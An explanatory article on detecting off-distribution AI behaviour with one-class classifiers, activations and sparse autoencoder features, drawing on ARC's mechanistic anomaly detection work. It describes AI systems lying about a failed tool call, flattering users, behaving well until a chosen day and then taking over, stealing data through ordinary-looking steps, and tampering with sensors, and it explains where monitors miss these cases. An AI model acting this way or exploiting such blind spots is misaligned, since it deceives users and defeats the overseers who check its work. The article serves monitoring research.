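# Detecting off-distribution AI behaviour with one-class classifiers and tracing it to internal features

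## What a one-class detector does and what it needs

One-class classification is a form of anomaly detection in which a statistical model learns from examples of a single kind. In AI safety, these are examples of behaviour the system's developers approve of, and the trained model, called a one-class classifier, scores how far new behaviour departs from them. Developers use this method because they cannot collect examples of failures nobody has seen yet. If the classifier works on a neural network's internal activity, engineers can also try to trace an alarm back to the parts of the network that triggered it.

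*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such unforeseen failures, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD). In one conversation, a user asks an assistant to create a gym playlist. The assistant calls a software function that creates playlists, the function returns an error, and the assistant congratulates the user on the new playlist. In the benchmark's training data, function calls always succeed and are labelled "safe". A guard model, which is a classifier trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe, learns from this that function calls are harmless, so it labels this conversation safe despite the lie. A detector of unfamiliar cases flags the conversation because the training data contain no failed calls.

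The case illustrates the principle but makes detection look more effective than it was. On the test set of such conversations, adding a detector to the guard model raised the share of failures caught from 0.6% to only 2.7%. Also, the error message is what makes the conversation unfamiliar, so an assistant that reported the error honestly might well have triggered the same alarm.

### Two classes or one

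A guard model is a two-class classifier. Its makers label good and bad examples and train the model to tell them apart; Feng and colleagues used 85,164 labelled conversations. The model also classifies cases unlike any labelled example, although nothing in its training determined the right class for them. The approach therefore assumes that future failures will resemble the labelled ones, at least in the ways that lead the model to classify them as bad. In the MOOD tests, one guard model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kind it was trained on, and an average of 38.8% across seven kinds it was not trained on.

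A one-class classifier learns what region the good examples occupy and treats anything outside it as suspect. It doesn't need to assume that failures have anything in common, which is an advantage because, as *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) points out, anomalies are not necessarily similar to one another. For example, a lie about a playlist, a piece of insecure code and a flattering answer don't form a natural group.

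A one-class classifier assumes that failures differ from the approved examples in whatever it measures, and that the approved examples cover what the system legitimately does. The second assumption is harder to meet for a general-purpose model, because users keep finding new harmless uses for it. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, fitted one-class detectors to six language models and warn that harmless inputs may receive high anomaly scores simply because the training data contain few like them. They add that two-class detectors also perform worse when harmless inputs change, and that these detectors also need their unsafe examples to stay representative as attackers invent new methods.

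### Activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers), which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the vectors of that token and earlier ones, and adds it to the token's vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is called an activation. An activation has about 4,096 entries in some of the models Chen and colleagues studied. They recorded one activation per case, at the last token of the model's response, from a layer in the middle or later part of the stack.

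A single entry of an activation seldom has a meaning that people can name. One widely held explanation is that models represent more concepts than an activation has dimensions, and fit them in by giving each concept a direction nearly at right angles to the others. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to undo this packing. Its encoder turns an activation *a* into a much longer vector *z*, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from *z*:

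z = ReLU(W_E a + b_E)

â = W_D z + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make the following quantity small, on average, over many activations:

‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term adds up the entries of *z*, which penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the dictionaries that Chen and colleagues describe, roughly 100 of 16,384 entries are active for a typical input. Each entry is a feature, which people can often name by looking at the texts that activate it. In the playlist case, an engineer would want to know whether the alarm came from a feature for error messages or one for false statements, because the two would require different responses.

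### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A one-class detector reduces an activation, or its features, to a single number called the anomaly score. The detector is built from a reference set of approved examples, and a higher score means the new activation is less like the activations from that set. One simple score is the distance between the new activation and the average activation over the reference set.

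To raise an alarm, the detector also needs a threshold. Feng and colleagues write S(x) for the score of a conversation x and choose a threshold t such that

P(S(x) > t) = α

where the probability runs over safe conversations of the familiar kind. The number α is the false-positive rate, the share of approved cases that the detector flags. They set it at 1%, which on their 2,160 safe test conversations amounts to about 22 false alarms. Recall is the share of bad cases that score above the same threshold. Engineers can fit the detector and set its threshold without a single bad example, but they cannot measure recall without some. Known failures therefore remain necessary for testing.

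AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen approved one. Five invented cases are enough to compute it by hand.

| Case | Kind | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| A | bad | 9 |
| B | approved | 7 |
| C | bad | 6 |
| D | approved | 3 |
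| E | approved | 2 |

Pairing each of the two bad cases with each of the three approved cases gives six pairs. Bad case A scores higher than all three approved cases, while bad case C scores higher than D and E but lower than B. The bad case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83; random scores would give 0.5 on average. With a threshold of 5, the detector flags A, B and C, for a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of one third. Raising the threshold to 8 removes the false alarm but halves the recall.

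A detector with a good AUROC can still miss many unsafe cases, since a deployed monitor runs at one threshold, usually a strict one. In tests by Chen and colleagues on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the best one-class method reached an AUROC of 0.937, against 0.972 for a linear probe, a simple two-class classifier trained with labelled unsafe examples. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the one-class method caught 45.7% of the unsafe cases and the probe caught 90.5%. Chen and colleagues interpret the gap in AUROC as the performance lost by not assuming that the unsafe cases are known in advance. When developers know what failure to expect and have examples of it, labels are worth using.

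### Origins of the method

The statistics behind one-class detectors go back at least to 1963, when Vladimir Vapnik and a co-author described a set of unlabelled points by separating it from the origin with a flat boundary. That method could draw only flat boundaries in the original data and could not handle outliers. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 1999) removed both limits. Its algorithm looks for a small region that holds most of the data. The user chooses a number ν between 0 and 1 in advance, which caps the share of training points left outside. The algorithm first maps the data into another space, usually of much higher dimension, where a flat boundary can correspond to a curved one in the original data. It then moves the boundary as far from the origin as possible, with a penalty for each point on the wrong side.

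This is easier than estimating the data's full probability distribution, and Schölkopf and colleagues argued that it is often enough for detecting novelty. They tried the algorithm on handwritten digits, and most of the twenty images it ranked as the worst outliers were atypical or mislabelled. They had to append each digit's label to its image to make the labelling errors detectable, because no detector could tell from the image alone that someone had filed a well-drawn 4 as a 9. Detecting the playlist lie likewise requires the error message, because a sentence announcing a new playlist is ordinary on its own.

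Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues applied the approach to deep neural networks in *Deep One-Class Classification* (2018). Most earlier deep methods reused networks trained for another task, such as compressing or generating data. Ruff and colleagues instead trained the network for anomaly detection from the start. They tested it on standard image collections and adversarially altered pictures of stop signs.

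Paul Christiano's 2022 proposal, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, moved the search inside the model: flag an output when the model produces it for a different reason from the one that explains its outputs on trusted inputs. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting at what a model represents internally but may not report.)

### Three meanings of "anomalous"

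An input can be anomalous, as when a user writes a dangerous request in a letter-substitution cipher. An output can also be anomalous when the input is routine. In one MOOD conversation, a user asks a plain question about spark plugs, and the assistant answers by lavishly praising the user's sharp mind. Four of Feng and colleagues' test sets contain unusual prompts, and three contain unusual responses to familiar prompts. Christiano's proposal adds the case in which an unusual internal process produces an ordinary output.

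These can differ in an image classifier with a backdoor. Suppose an attacker has trained a classifier of road sign photographs to answer "speed limit" whenever a small yellow sticker appears in the picture.

- A stop sign half covered in snow is an unusual input. If the classifier recognises the sign's shape and answers "stop", then both the output and the process behind it are normal, and an alarm would be a false one.
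- A clean stop sign with the sticker is almost an ordinary photograph, and "speed limit" is a label that the classifier gives all day. What is unusual is the process, in which the sticker overrides the shape of the sign. Had the attacker picked a label that the classifier hardly ever gives, the output would stand out as well.
- A real speed-limit sign with the sticker gets the correct label. A monitor that compares outputs with the truth has nothing to find here, yet the backdoor may have been at work.

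The last case is also the hardest to judge. A reply to Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* points out that when a prompt is optimised to force a particular answer and that answer happens to be correct, it is hard to know how far the abnormal mechanism was involved. Jenner acknowledges that researchers have no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism. His working version of the task starts with a network, a set of trusted inputs on which the network's behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a set of untrusted inputs to classify as normal or anomalous.

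This distinction matters when fitting a detector to activations, because an activation reflects the input, the output that the model is preparing and the computation in between, and any of them can raise the score. Snow on the sign, for example, changes the activations too. A model may behave anomalously on innocuous inputs and normally on outliers, according to the abstract of the Alignment Research Center text. A high score alone doesn't show which of these has happened.

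### The order of the work

Getting from a collection of approved examples to a decision about one piece of behaviour takes six steps.

1. Developers choose the reference class, meaning the kind of behaviour they approve of, and collect a reference set to stand in for it. Any bad example that slips in teaches the detector to accept its like.
2. They fit a one-class classifier to the model's activations or SAE features on that set, or to a record of how the model's parts produced each output. For this they need access to the model's internals, which an outside customer of a commercial system usually lacks.
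3. They set the threshold on approved cases kept out of the fitting, then measure recall on whatever known failures they have.
4. When an alarm comes, they divide the score among the internal features that contributed to it. This is attribution.
5. They change those features while the model runs and watch whether the behaviour changes. A feature can raise the score without having caused anything, and an intervention of this kind helps to tell the difference.
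6. Someone decides whether the behaviour is harmful or merely new. If it is harmless, the developers can add examples of it to the reference set and refit the detector, so that similar cases no longer trigger an alarm.

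## Choosing the examples of approved behaviour

Before collecting examples, developers decide what counts as one case, what they must verify before approving it, and how to describe the class of approved cases. These decisions determine what the detector will flag as unusual.

### What counts as one case

A case can be an input, a response, a single step by an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task), or an agent's whole session. A detector fitted to inputs alone cannot catch the flattering answer about spark plugs in Feng and colleagues' benchmark, because the question was ordinary. Responses contain more of the evidence, but an agent's misbehaviour may be spread over many of them. Suppose an agent steals data by opening a customer's file, compressing a folder and sending an email. Each step may occur thousands of times in approved work, so a detector fitted to single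 steps would miss the theft, but one fitted to whole sessions might catch it.

Sessions are harder to cover with examples than steps are. A thousand approved sessions of fifty steps each provide 50,000 example steps but only 1,000 example sessions, and sessions can vary in far more ways than steps can. The 50,000 steps also cover less variety than 50,000 independent steps would, because steps from the same session resemble each other; a single session on an unusual task, for example, adds fifty unusual steps.

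### What approval certifies

Developers can certify that the outcome of a case was good, or that the process behind it was normal. Outcomes are usually easier to check. Roger and colleagues (2023), for example, generated stories with questions about them, and for each recorded the truth and a measurement that could be wrong. They kept a separate trusted set in which they knew the measurement matched the truth. The experimental paper *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) also uses this design.

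A good outcome does not show that the process behind it was normal. In a 2023 interview with Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher Mark Xu, Daniel Filan imagines a model that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over the world. If training stops at day 40, every outcome in the reference set is good, but all of them came from a plan that includes the takeover.

To certify the process, developers would need to know what the model was doing internally, but they want the detector because they lack that knowledge. Xu admits that he doesn't quite know how to verify that a set of examples is clean. One of his ideas is to start from a model with random weights, which is too incoherent to hack anything, and ask whether a more sophisticated version gets its good results for the same reasons.

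Christiano's proposal for the Alignment Research Center allows a little contamination in the reference set, as long as bad causes account for less than some small share ε of the behaviour. But the detector cannot distinguish this contamination from a legitimate cause that is equally rare. In Christiano's example, ε is one in a billion and there are a billion equally common legitimate causes. Each legitimate cause is then as rare as the contamination the developers allowed, so the detector may flag an ordinary case.

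### Examples, a bounded job or a trusted model

The simplest way to specify the reference class is to define it by the reference set. Developers collect examples, and the detector uses its own measure of similarity to classify every case the examples don't cover.

Developers can choose examples more easily when a model has a narrow job. Xu compares the traditional problem to a factory that makes widgets. Nobody can describe every bad widget, but the average widget is good, so the factory can measure each one and reject those that are several standard deviations from the mean on two or more measurements. This works because the factory makes one product. Similarly, if a model only copies totals from invoices into a spreadsheet, its developers can write down what it should do and sample most of the situations it will meet.

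A third option is to define approved behaviour as whatever a slower, trusted model would have done. This requires a trusted model that can do the same work.

General-purpose models make the first option difficult and the second impossible. Xu describes a procedure that illustrates the difficulty. Developers list every mechanism that was active on the clean set, flag any others, inspect those, and add the harmless ones to the list. He estimates a false-positive rate of roughly 1/N if new cases come from the same distribution as the N clean ones.

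That estimate is too low if there are many rare kinds of legitimate behaviour, because their probabilities add up. Suppose approved use consists of a million equally common kinds, and developers draw a million cases at random. The probability that a given kind never turns up is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

About 37% of new approved cases would then be of a kind missing from the list, even though neither the users nor the model has changed. The figure falls if many kinds of task share one mechanism, so it depends heavily on how broadly developers define a mechanism.

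### The diamond and the camera

Christiano's main example is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras. A machine-learning model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will have tampered with the cameras.

The reference set consists of situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. In these situations, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture still doesn't change, but now because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. ARC hopes to build a detector that compares the explanations for the pictures, since one that compared only the pictures would miss the theft.

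The detector's performance depends heavily on which honest situations the reference set contains. Christiano lists three ways in which the diamond can appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, a clever defence stops a thief, or someone tampers with the sensors. If the reference set contains no attempted robberies, a successful defence is as unfamiliar as tampering, and he accepts that the detector may treat both as equally anomalous. He still thinks such a detector could be useful, because developers might be content to flag every unfamiliar situation and supervise it more closely, and a system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people.

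David Matolcsi, who used to work on this research at ARC, is more pessimistic. His essay *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), which shares its title with the experimental paper, describes a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. The diamond is safe and the cameras worked, but none of the reference cases involved nanobots or the physics they rely on. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary could put this defence on the normal side and sensor tampering on the other.

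Matolcsi's former colleagues at ARC agreed that cases like this would cause false alarms, but disagreed with him about how strange a case would have to be. He expects an alarm whenever a robber brings a somewhat different drill, while they expected alarms only for more outlandish events. He doubts that the disagreement means much until someone has a working algorithm to test it on.

### Answers to the problem of novelty

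Xu's first answer, in the interview with Filan, is that a new input doesn't necessarily require a new kind of reasoning. A model that has learned to add can use the same method on numbers larger than any it saw in training. Likewise, an AI journalist covering its first attempted coup can look at what happened and describe it, as it does with any other story. Xu would want an alarm if the model began inventing facts instead.

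Filan replies with an example in which an AI system commands the army that faces the coup. The system has to solve a problem it has never considered, and its reasoning resembles its earlier reasoning only at a very general level. At that level, "wait until you can take over, then do it" is also one unchanging pattern. A definition of "mechanism" loose enough to include the system's new plan might therefore also include a betrayal.

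Xu's other answer is that the detector should examine only the link between the diamond and the sensors, and ignore how the plan works. Suppose the devil appears and the AI system can save the diamond only by beating him at chess. Xu grants that playing chess is probably a new mechanism for guarding a vault, but the owner doesn't care why the diamond is still there, as long as it appears on camera because it is there.

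Xu adds a scale under the diamond to isolate that link. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the reference cases, so that the camera and the scale each register a diamond half of the time. If the two sensors were independent, they would both register one in a quarter of cases. They actually do so in half, because the diamond sets off both. Faults can set off either sensor but hardly ever both at once, so an explanation of the reference cases that ignores simultaneous faults loses very little accuracy, perhaps one part in a thousand. If someone then fakes both readings, the same explanation fails completely on the new case, and Xu would treat that failure as the alarm. A new kind of wall would not set off the alarm, because the diamond would stay in place and set off both sensors in the usual way.

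Matolcsi discusses a related test, which removes some of the AI system's actions and predicts the result. If half of an honest defence is removed, the diamond may be stolen, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If half of a tampering plan is removed, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. He thinks the idea is clever but finds errors in both directions. If the robber also attacks the cameras and the AI system defends them, removing half of the defence makes the cameras show conflicting images, so the test flags honest work. If the system hires people to do the tampering, removing part of the plan probably cancels the whole operation, so the cameras never show conflicting images and the test misses the tampering. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges the first problem but has no solution to it.

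Xu's answer based on sensors is the more precise of the two, but it applies where developers have several independent measurements of one fact they care about, such as a camera and a scale in a vault. It is much less clear what the second sensor would be for a request such as "write a fair summary of this dispute".

### A model with the same motive throughout

Matolcsi also has an objection that would apply even if novelty caused no false alarms. A model might behave well in training because good behaviour helps it to gain power later, then betray its users when betrayal serves the same end. Because its reason for acting hasn't changed, a detector of unusual reasons may miss the betrayal. The model may also have taken small subversive actions that nobody noticed in training, so the reference set would already contain milder examples of the betrayal. Matolcsi suspects that no sufficiently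 diverse training set can be clean enough to exclude them.

Christiano hoped that a detector could tell the two situations apart by what makes the answers vary. In training, the model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world while its decision to be honest stays fixed, but at the moment of betrayal they vary with its strategy. Xu handles the day-50 case similarly. A full explanation of why the model behaved well in training must include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" always returned true. On day 50 it returns false, so the explanation no longer applies, and the detector can raise an alarm without knowing what the model is about to do.

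Xu himself points out a problem with this answer. If every training example dates from before 2024, the first 2024 date the model sees also changes something that had always been constant. The objection and the reply therefore both depend on how much detail an explanation contains. "The model pursues power" is too coarse to separate the betrayal from the good behaviour before it, while a list of everything that stayed constant in training would raise a false alarm as soon as the year changed. Matolcsi accepts that some level of detail in between may work, but says he never understood why ARC believes there must be one.

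### Broad coverage or generalisation

Jenner distinguishes two uses of a detector, which makes it easier to choose the examples. In the first, developers build a trusted set so broad that they can accept flagging everything outside it. In the second, they have only easy trusted cases, and the detector has to classify hard cases correctly.

He imagines a company staffed entirely by AI systems, with a human auditor whom those systems might try to fool. For a few periods, the owner monitors everything the company does and confirms that nobody deceived the auditor. If such monitoring can settle any case, given enough effort, the owner can extend the trusted set to most of what the company does and send everything else for a thorough audit. This approach suits failures that are rare but disastrous, because the owner can accept some wasted audits to prevent one.

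Some of the company's activities may be too complex to verify, even with a thorough audit. The trusted set then contains only simpler activities, and the detector must apply the distinction between honest and deceptive work to cases that nobody can check. Jenner thinks this requires something more, such as the sensor argument above or a way of interpreting the model's internals. In his list of research projects, he notes that the shift between trusted cases and normal new ones varies between detection problems, and he calls for research into which differences between these problems matter most.

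If checking cases is possible but takes effort, developers should therefore put that effort into widening the reference set. If they cannot check cases at all, adding more easy examples will make the estimate of easy behaviour more accurate but will not reduce the uncertainty about hard cases.

### A slower model as the standard

ARC's "safe distillation" is the most developed version of the trusted-model option. *Research update towards a law of iterated expectations* lists it as one of three possible applications of ARC's theoretical work. Safe distillation starts with a trusted model T that reasons at length before it answers. Developers train a faster model U to solve the same tasks, but worry that U gives good answers only during training. A case is anomalous when U acts differently from how T would have acted. The detector has to recognise this in about the time U takes to answer, without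 running T.

This definition makes "unusual" precise. If each task has a single safe answer, it also solves the nanobot problem, because a harmless new method that leads to T's answer doesn't count as an anomaly. Matolcsi makes this simplification by assuming that both models answer only yes-or-no questions. But if T would write one good essay and U writes another, we can infer little about safety from the difference.

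Matolcsi also grants that a fast detector is possible in principle. U was solving the same problems as T, so the right part of U's internal activity might reveal what T would have answered, but he does not see how anyone would find that part. ARC's rough idea was to match components of U with components of T that play the same role. Suppose U is a strong chess program and T is the minimax algorithm, which works through every possible continuation and takes exponential time. They often choose the same move, but Matolcsi cannot imagine which parts of an exhaustive search would correspond to which activations in U. The difficulty remains if T writes out long chains of reasoning while U answers in one pass through the network. If the models can also search the web, an explanation of why they agree has to include facts about the web.

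He concludes that developers with a trusted model would still have to detect anomalies from a set of examples. They can use the trusted model, T, to prepare that set by running it on a sample of cases and keeping those on which U agrees with it. They can use any disagreements as test cases, but if U behaves well whenever it recognises that it is in training, the sample will contain no betrayals to test the detector on. Developers can also run T on a random sample during deployment, though checking 1% of cases would miss a single catastrophic betrayal 99% of the time.

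### Why rarity depends on the coordinates

Developers could try to avoid these disputes by estimating the probability density of approved cases and flagging new cases as unusual where that density is low. But density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it depends on the scale developers use to measure the cases.

Let X follow an exponential distribution with rate 1. Its density is e^(−x), which falls as x grows, so large values are rare. The 1% of values with the lowest density are those above about 4.61. Now record the same cases on another scale:

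U = 1 − e^(−X)

Nothing is lost, since X = −ln(1 − U) recovers the original value. To find the density on the new scale, divide the old density by the rate at which the new coordinate changes with the old one:

p_U(u) = p_X(x) / |du/dx| = e^(−x) / e^(−x) = 1

U is uniform between 0 and 1, so no value is rarer than any other. The cases with X above 4.61 are now those with U above 0.99, and they still make up 1% of the total. The cases with U between 0.50 and 0.51 also make up 1%, and they correspond to unremarkable values of X, between about 0.69 and 0.71. On the new scale, density gives no reason to flag one group rather than the other.

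Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove much more general versions of this result in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a continuous and reversible change of the coordinates used to describe the cases should not change which of them are anomalies. Density-based methods violate this principle. If the density is positive everywhere on a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), a reversible change of coordinates can give every point any density, as long as the chosen densities vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum. In two or more dimensions, another change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution.

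They also built an example from pixel colours. Most pixels are nearly black and a few are white, so a person would pick out the white ones. But the true density is about 0.001 for both black and white, and 0.0001 for one dark shade of grey, so a detector with a perfect density model picks out the grey.

Developers also choose what will count as rare in a model's internal activity when they select a layer, rescale an activation or replace it with SAE features. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's approach, Eric Neyman points out that naive outlier detection treats all directions in activation space as equally important, though some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. The problem also arises with discrete data such as text. Le Lan and Dinh note that the way developers divide text into tokens can change the probabilities of inputs with nearly the same meaning.

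One possible remedy is to score a case by the ratio of two densities, one for approved cases and one for a chosen background. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But choosing a background amounts to guessing what anomalies look like, and developers turned to one-class detection to avoid that guess.

### When approved examples are enough

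The dependence on coordinates leaves open whether some cleverer algorithm could learn the right boundary from approved examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend their 2022 conference paper on this question. They call a pair of distributions a domain: one distribution produces the approved cases and the other produces everything the detector should flag. The algorithm A receives a sample S of n approved cases and picks a classifier from an available family H. Detection is learnable over a collection of domains if one algorithm satisfies

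E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

for every domain D in the collection. R is the expected error on a mixture of the domain's two distributions, and inf R(h) is the lowest error that any classifier h in H can approach. The algorithm has to succeed without knowing which domain it faces.

No method can learn the best classifier in H from approved examples alone in every domain, unless all the classifiers in H accept and flag the same cases. This is because the same case can sometimes come from either the approved or the bad distribution, and a classifier can then avoid every false alarm or every miss, but not both. The best compromise depends on how common the bad cases are, which can't be learned from approved examples.

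Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable if H can flag any given case, there is no limit to how many distinct cases its classifiers may accept, and its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that a family of classifiers can divide in every possible way, and it is generally finite for feed-forward neural networks. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning is possible.

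They also find conditions under which detection succeeds. Suppose there is one approved class, no overlap and a finite number of possible cases. Suppose also that H includes the classifier that accepts everything and, for each case, at least one classifier that flags it. Detection is then learnable if and only if H contains every possible classifier, except perhaps the one that flags everything. This is little help in practice, because an activation made up of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has 2^65,536 possible values.

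A more useful result applies when the space is bounded and there are only finitely many possible distributions of approved cases. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the lowest error both on approved cases and on each kind of bad case that might accompany them. Developers with one fixed reference class meet the finiteness condition, but they cannot check whether one classifier can handle all the failures they may face.

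Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition by letting the number of examples needed depend on the domain. They also place no restriction on the family of classifiers. Even then, the absence of overlap does not suffice, because infinitely many domains fit any finite sample. Their positive results add assumptions about the shape of the data:

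| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the domain? | Learnable with one sample size for all domains? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap wider than a fixed distance τ separates approved cases from the rest | Yes | Yes, if the approved region has a fixed maximum width |
| All approved distributions, or all the others, have densities that meet a fixed smoothness condition | Yes | Yes, if the approved region has a fixed maximum width |
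| The approved region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The approved region is convex and the approved distribution has a density | Yes | No, even with a fixed maximum width |

The algorithm behind the gap result accepts a case only if no domain consistent with the sample would make it bad, so in practice it accepts everything within τ of a reference example. Developers have to supply τ, and the distance again depends on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh also doubt the assumption of no overlap, because even slight Gaussian noise in the data gives every point a positive density.

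None of these theorems helps with benign novelty. In all of them, a detector is correct when it flags anything the approved distribution didn't produce, so an alarm about the nanobot defence would count as a success unless developers had put such defences in the reference class.

### What a written specification should record

A written specification should state which properties of the reference set the developers intended and which are accidents of collection, because the finished set alone is not enough to tell them apart. Explanation-based methods also need a specification. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a pipeline that combines an estimator of the model's behaviour with a description of the relevant inputs. The specification entries below are for an invented assistant that creates playlists.

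| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System and unit | Version 3 of the assistant, with its standing instructions and one playlist function; one case is a reply together with the conversation before it |
| What approval certifies | A reviewer compared the reply with the function's log and found it truthful; nobody certified the internal process |
| Remaining contamination | A second reviewer rechecked 500 cases and found two false claims, or 0.4% |
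| Origin | A random sample of conversations in English from March to May 2026 |
| Conditions that never varied | Every function call succeeded; no conversation exceeded twenty turns |
| Known legitimate gaps | Honest reports of failed calls; requests in other languages |
| Representation | Which layer and token supply the activation, and how the developers rescale it |
| Expected use | Only playlist requests; developers treat everything else as outside the class and send it for review |
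| Changes | Who may add cases, and what they must check first |

The entry for conditions that never varied needs particular care, because the detector is likely to raise false alarms when those conditions change. If the developers in this example had noticed that no function call failed, they could have provoked some failures and collected honest replies to them. The detector might then have learned to accept error messages while still flagging replies that congratulate the user after one.

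## Fitting a one-class model to activations and sparse features

A model with 32 layers produces 16,000 activation vectors while it processes a 500-token conversation. A one-class detector has to turn them into one score, so developers choose which activations to record before they choose a statistical model.

### What to record

Chen and colleagues chose a layer between 20 and 30 for each model, reasoning that features relevant to safety have formed by then, while the last layers focus increasingly on choosing the next word. They later tested this choice on three models by training new SAEs at several layers and measuring AUROC on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial attacks. In Llama 3 8B, the original layer, 25, gave 0.956, while layer 24 gave 0.799 and layer 8 gave 0.924. In Google's Gemma 4 26B, the original layer gave 0.828 and layer 12 gave 0.963. The comparison favours the original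 layers because all other settings had been selected for them. Even so, no simple rule about depth predicts the results, and developers can't repeat the comparison without examples of failures. *TrajGuard* (2026), which detects jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), uses labelled jailbreaks to select eight layers, so it is not a one-class method.

Developers must also decide which tokens to use. Chen and colleagues use the activation at the last token, which can draw on everything before it but may not retain every detail. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a monitor for software built on language models, averages the activations of all tokens at the second-to-last layer. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that averaging can hide an anomaly. For example, one entry of the activation might be 1, 1, 1 and 1 over four tokens of an approved text and 5, −3, 1 and 1 over four tokens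 of a suspicious one, but its average is 1 in both.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026), a method for models that control robots, avoids this by scoring each token position separately and keeping the highest score. With text, however, this makes false alarms more likely in longer responses. If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of causing one, a 500-token response would have a 39% chance.

A detector can also run before the model answers. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) computes an anomaly score while the model processes the prompt, early enough to block the request. But the prompt alone may not show whether the model's behaviour is acceptable. Chen and colleagues' safe data include HarmBench attacks that the model correctly refused, so the same kind of prompt can occur in both safe and unsafe cases.

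### Ranges and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest approach is to learn a normal range for each activation or feature separately. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) records each neuron's output on clean data and treats the interval between two quantiles, such as the 1st and 99th percentiles, as normal. An input's anomaly score is the number of neurons whose outputs fall outside their intervals. On twelve tabular datasets, the method's average AUROC was at least 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the best of eighteen competitors.

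Checking each feature against its own range can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference set, with a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. At the point (2, −2), one feature is high while the other is low. If the features follow a normal distribution, both values lie inside the 1st-to-99th-percentile range, which runs from −2.33 to 2.33, so neither adds to the score.

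Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. It assumes that approved activations form one roughly elliptical cloud, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and scores an activation *a* by

d²(a) = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

For the two features, Σ has ones on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Its determinant is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, and the formula becomes

d²(x, y) = (x² − 1.6xy + y²) / 0.36

d²(2, 2) = (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.44

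d²(2, −2) = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40

Both points are a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the mean. If the data are Gaussian, about 11% of approved cases have a squared Mahalanobis distance of at least 4.44, while about two in a billion reach 40.

The difference comes from how far the approved cases spread in each direction. Their variance is 1.8 along the line where the two features are equal, and 0.2 along the line where they are opposite. Each point has a squared length of 8, so the distances are 8/1.8 and 8/0.2. Because we divide by the variance, stretching or rotating the coordinates doesn't change the result. This removes part of the dependence on coordinates that Le Lan and Dinh described.

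The division also makes the method fragile, because the directions with the least variance count the most and a small error in estimating that variance changes the score a lot. For an activation with 4,096 entries, Σ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and developers can't invert it if they estimate it from fewer than 4,097 examples. Chen and colleagues add a small constant λ to every variance before inverting, which stabilises the result but weakens the correction for correlation. With λ = 1, which is far larger than the value they used, the two scores in the example would be 2.86 and 6.67.

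Another remedy is to use principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the directions in which the data vary most. *TrajGuard* combines PCA with a regularised covariance matrix. But in the two-feature example, keeping only the direction with variance 1.8 would miss the anomaly (2, −2), which would score zero because it has no component in that direction.

### Gaussian mixtures and one-class support vector machines

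A single ellipse fits badly when approved behaviour comes in several kinds. Suppose half of the reference set is programming help and half is casual conversation, and the two form separate clusters. The overall mean lies in the gap between them, so Mahalanobis distance is lowest for activations in a region with no approved cases.

A Gaussian mixture model uses several clouds instead of one. It estimates the probability density of approved activations and scores a new one by how low its density is:

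p(a) = Σ_k π_k N(a; μ_k, Σ_k)

S(a) = −log p(a)

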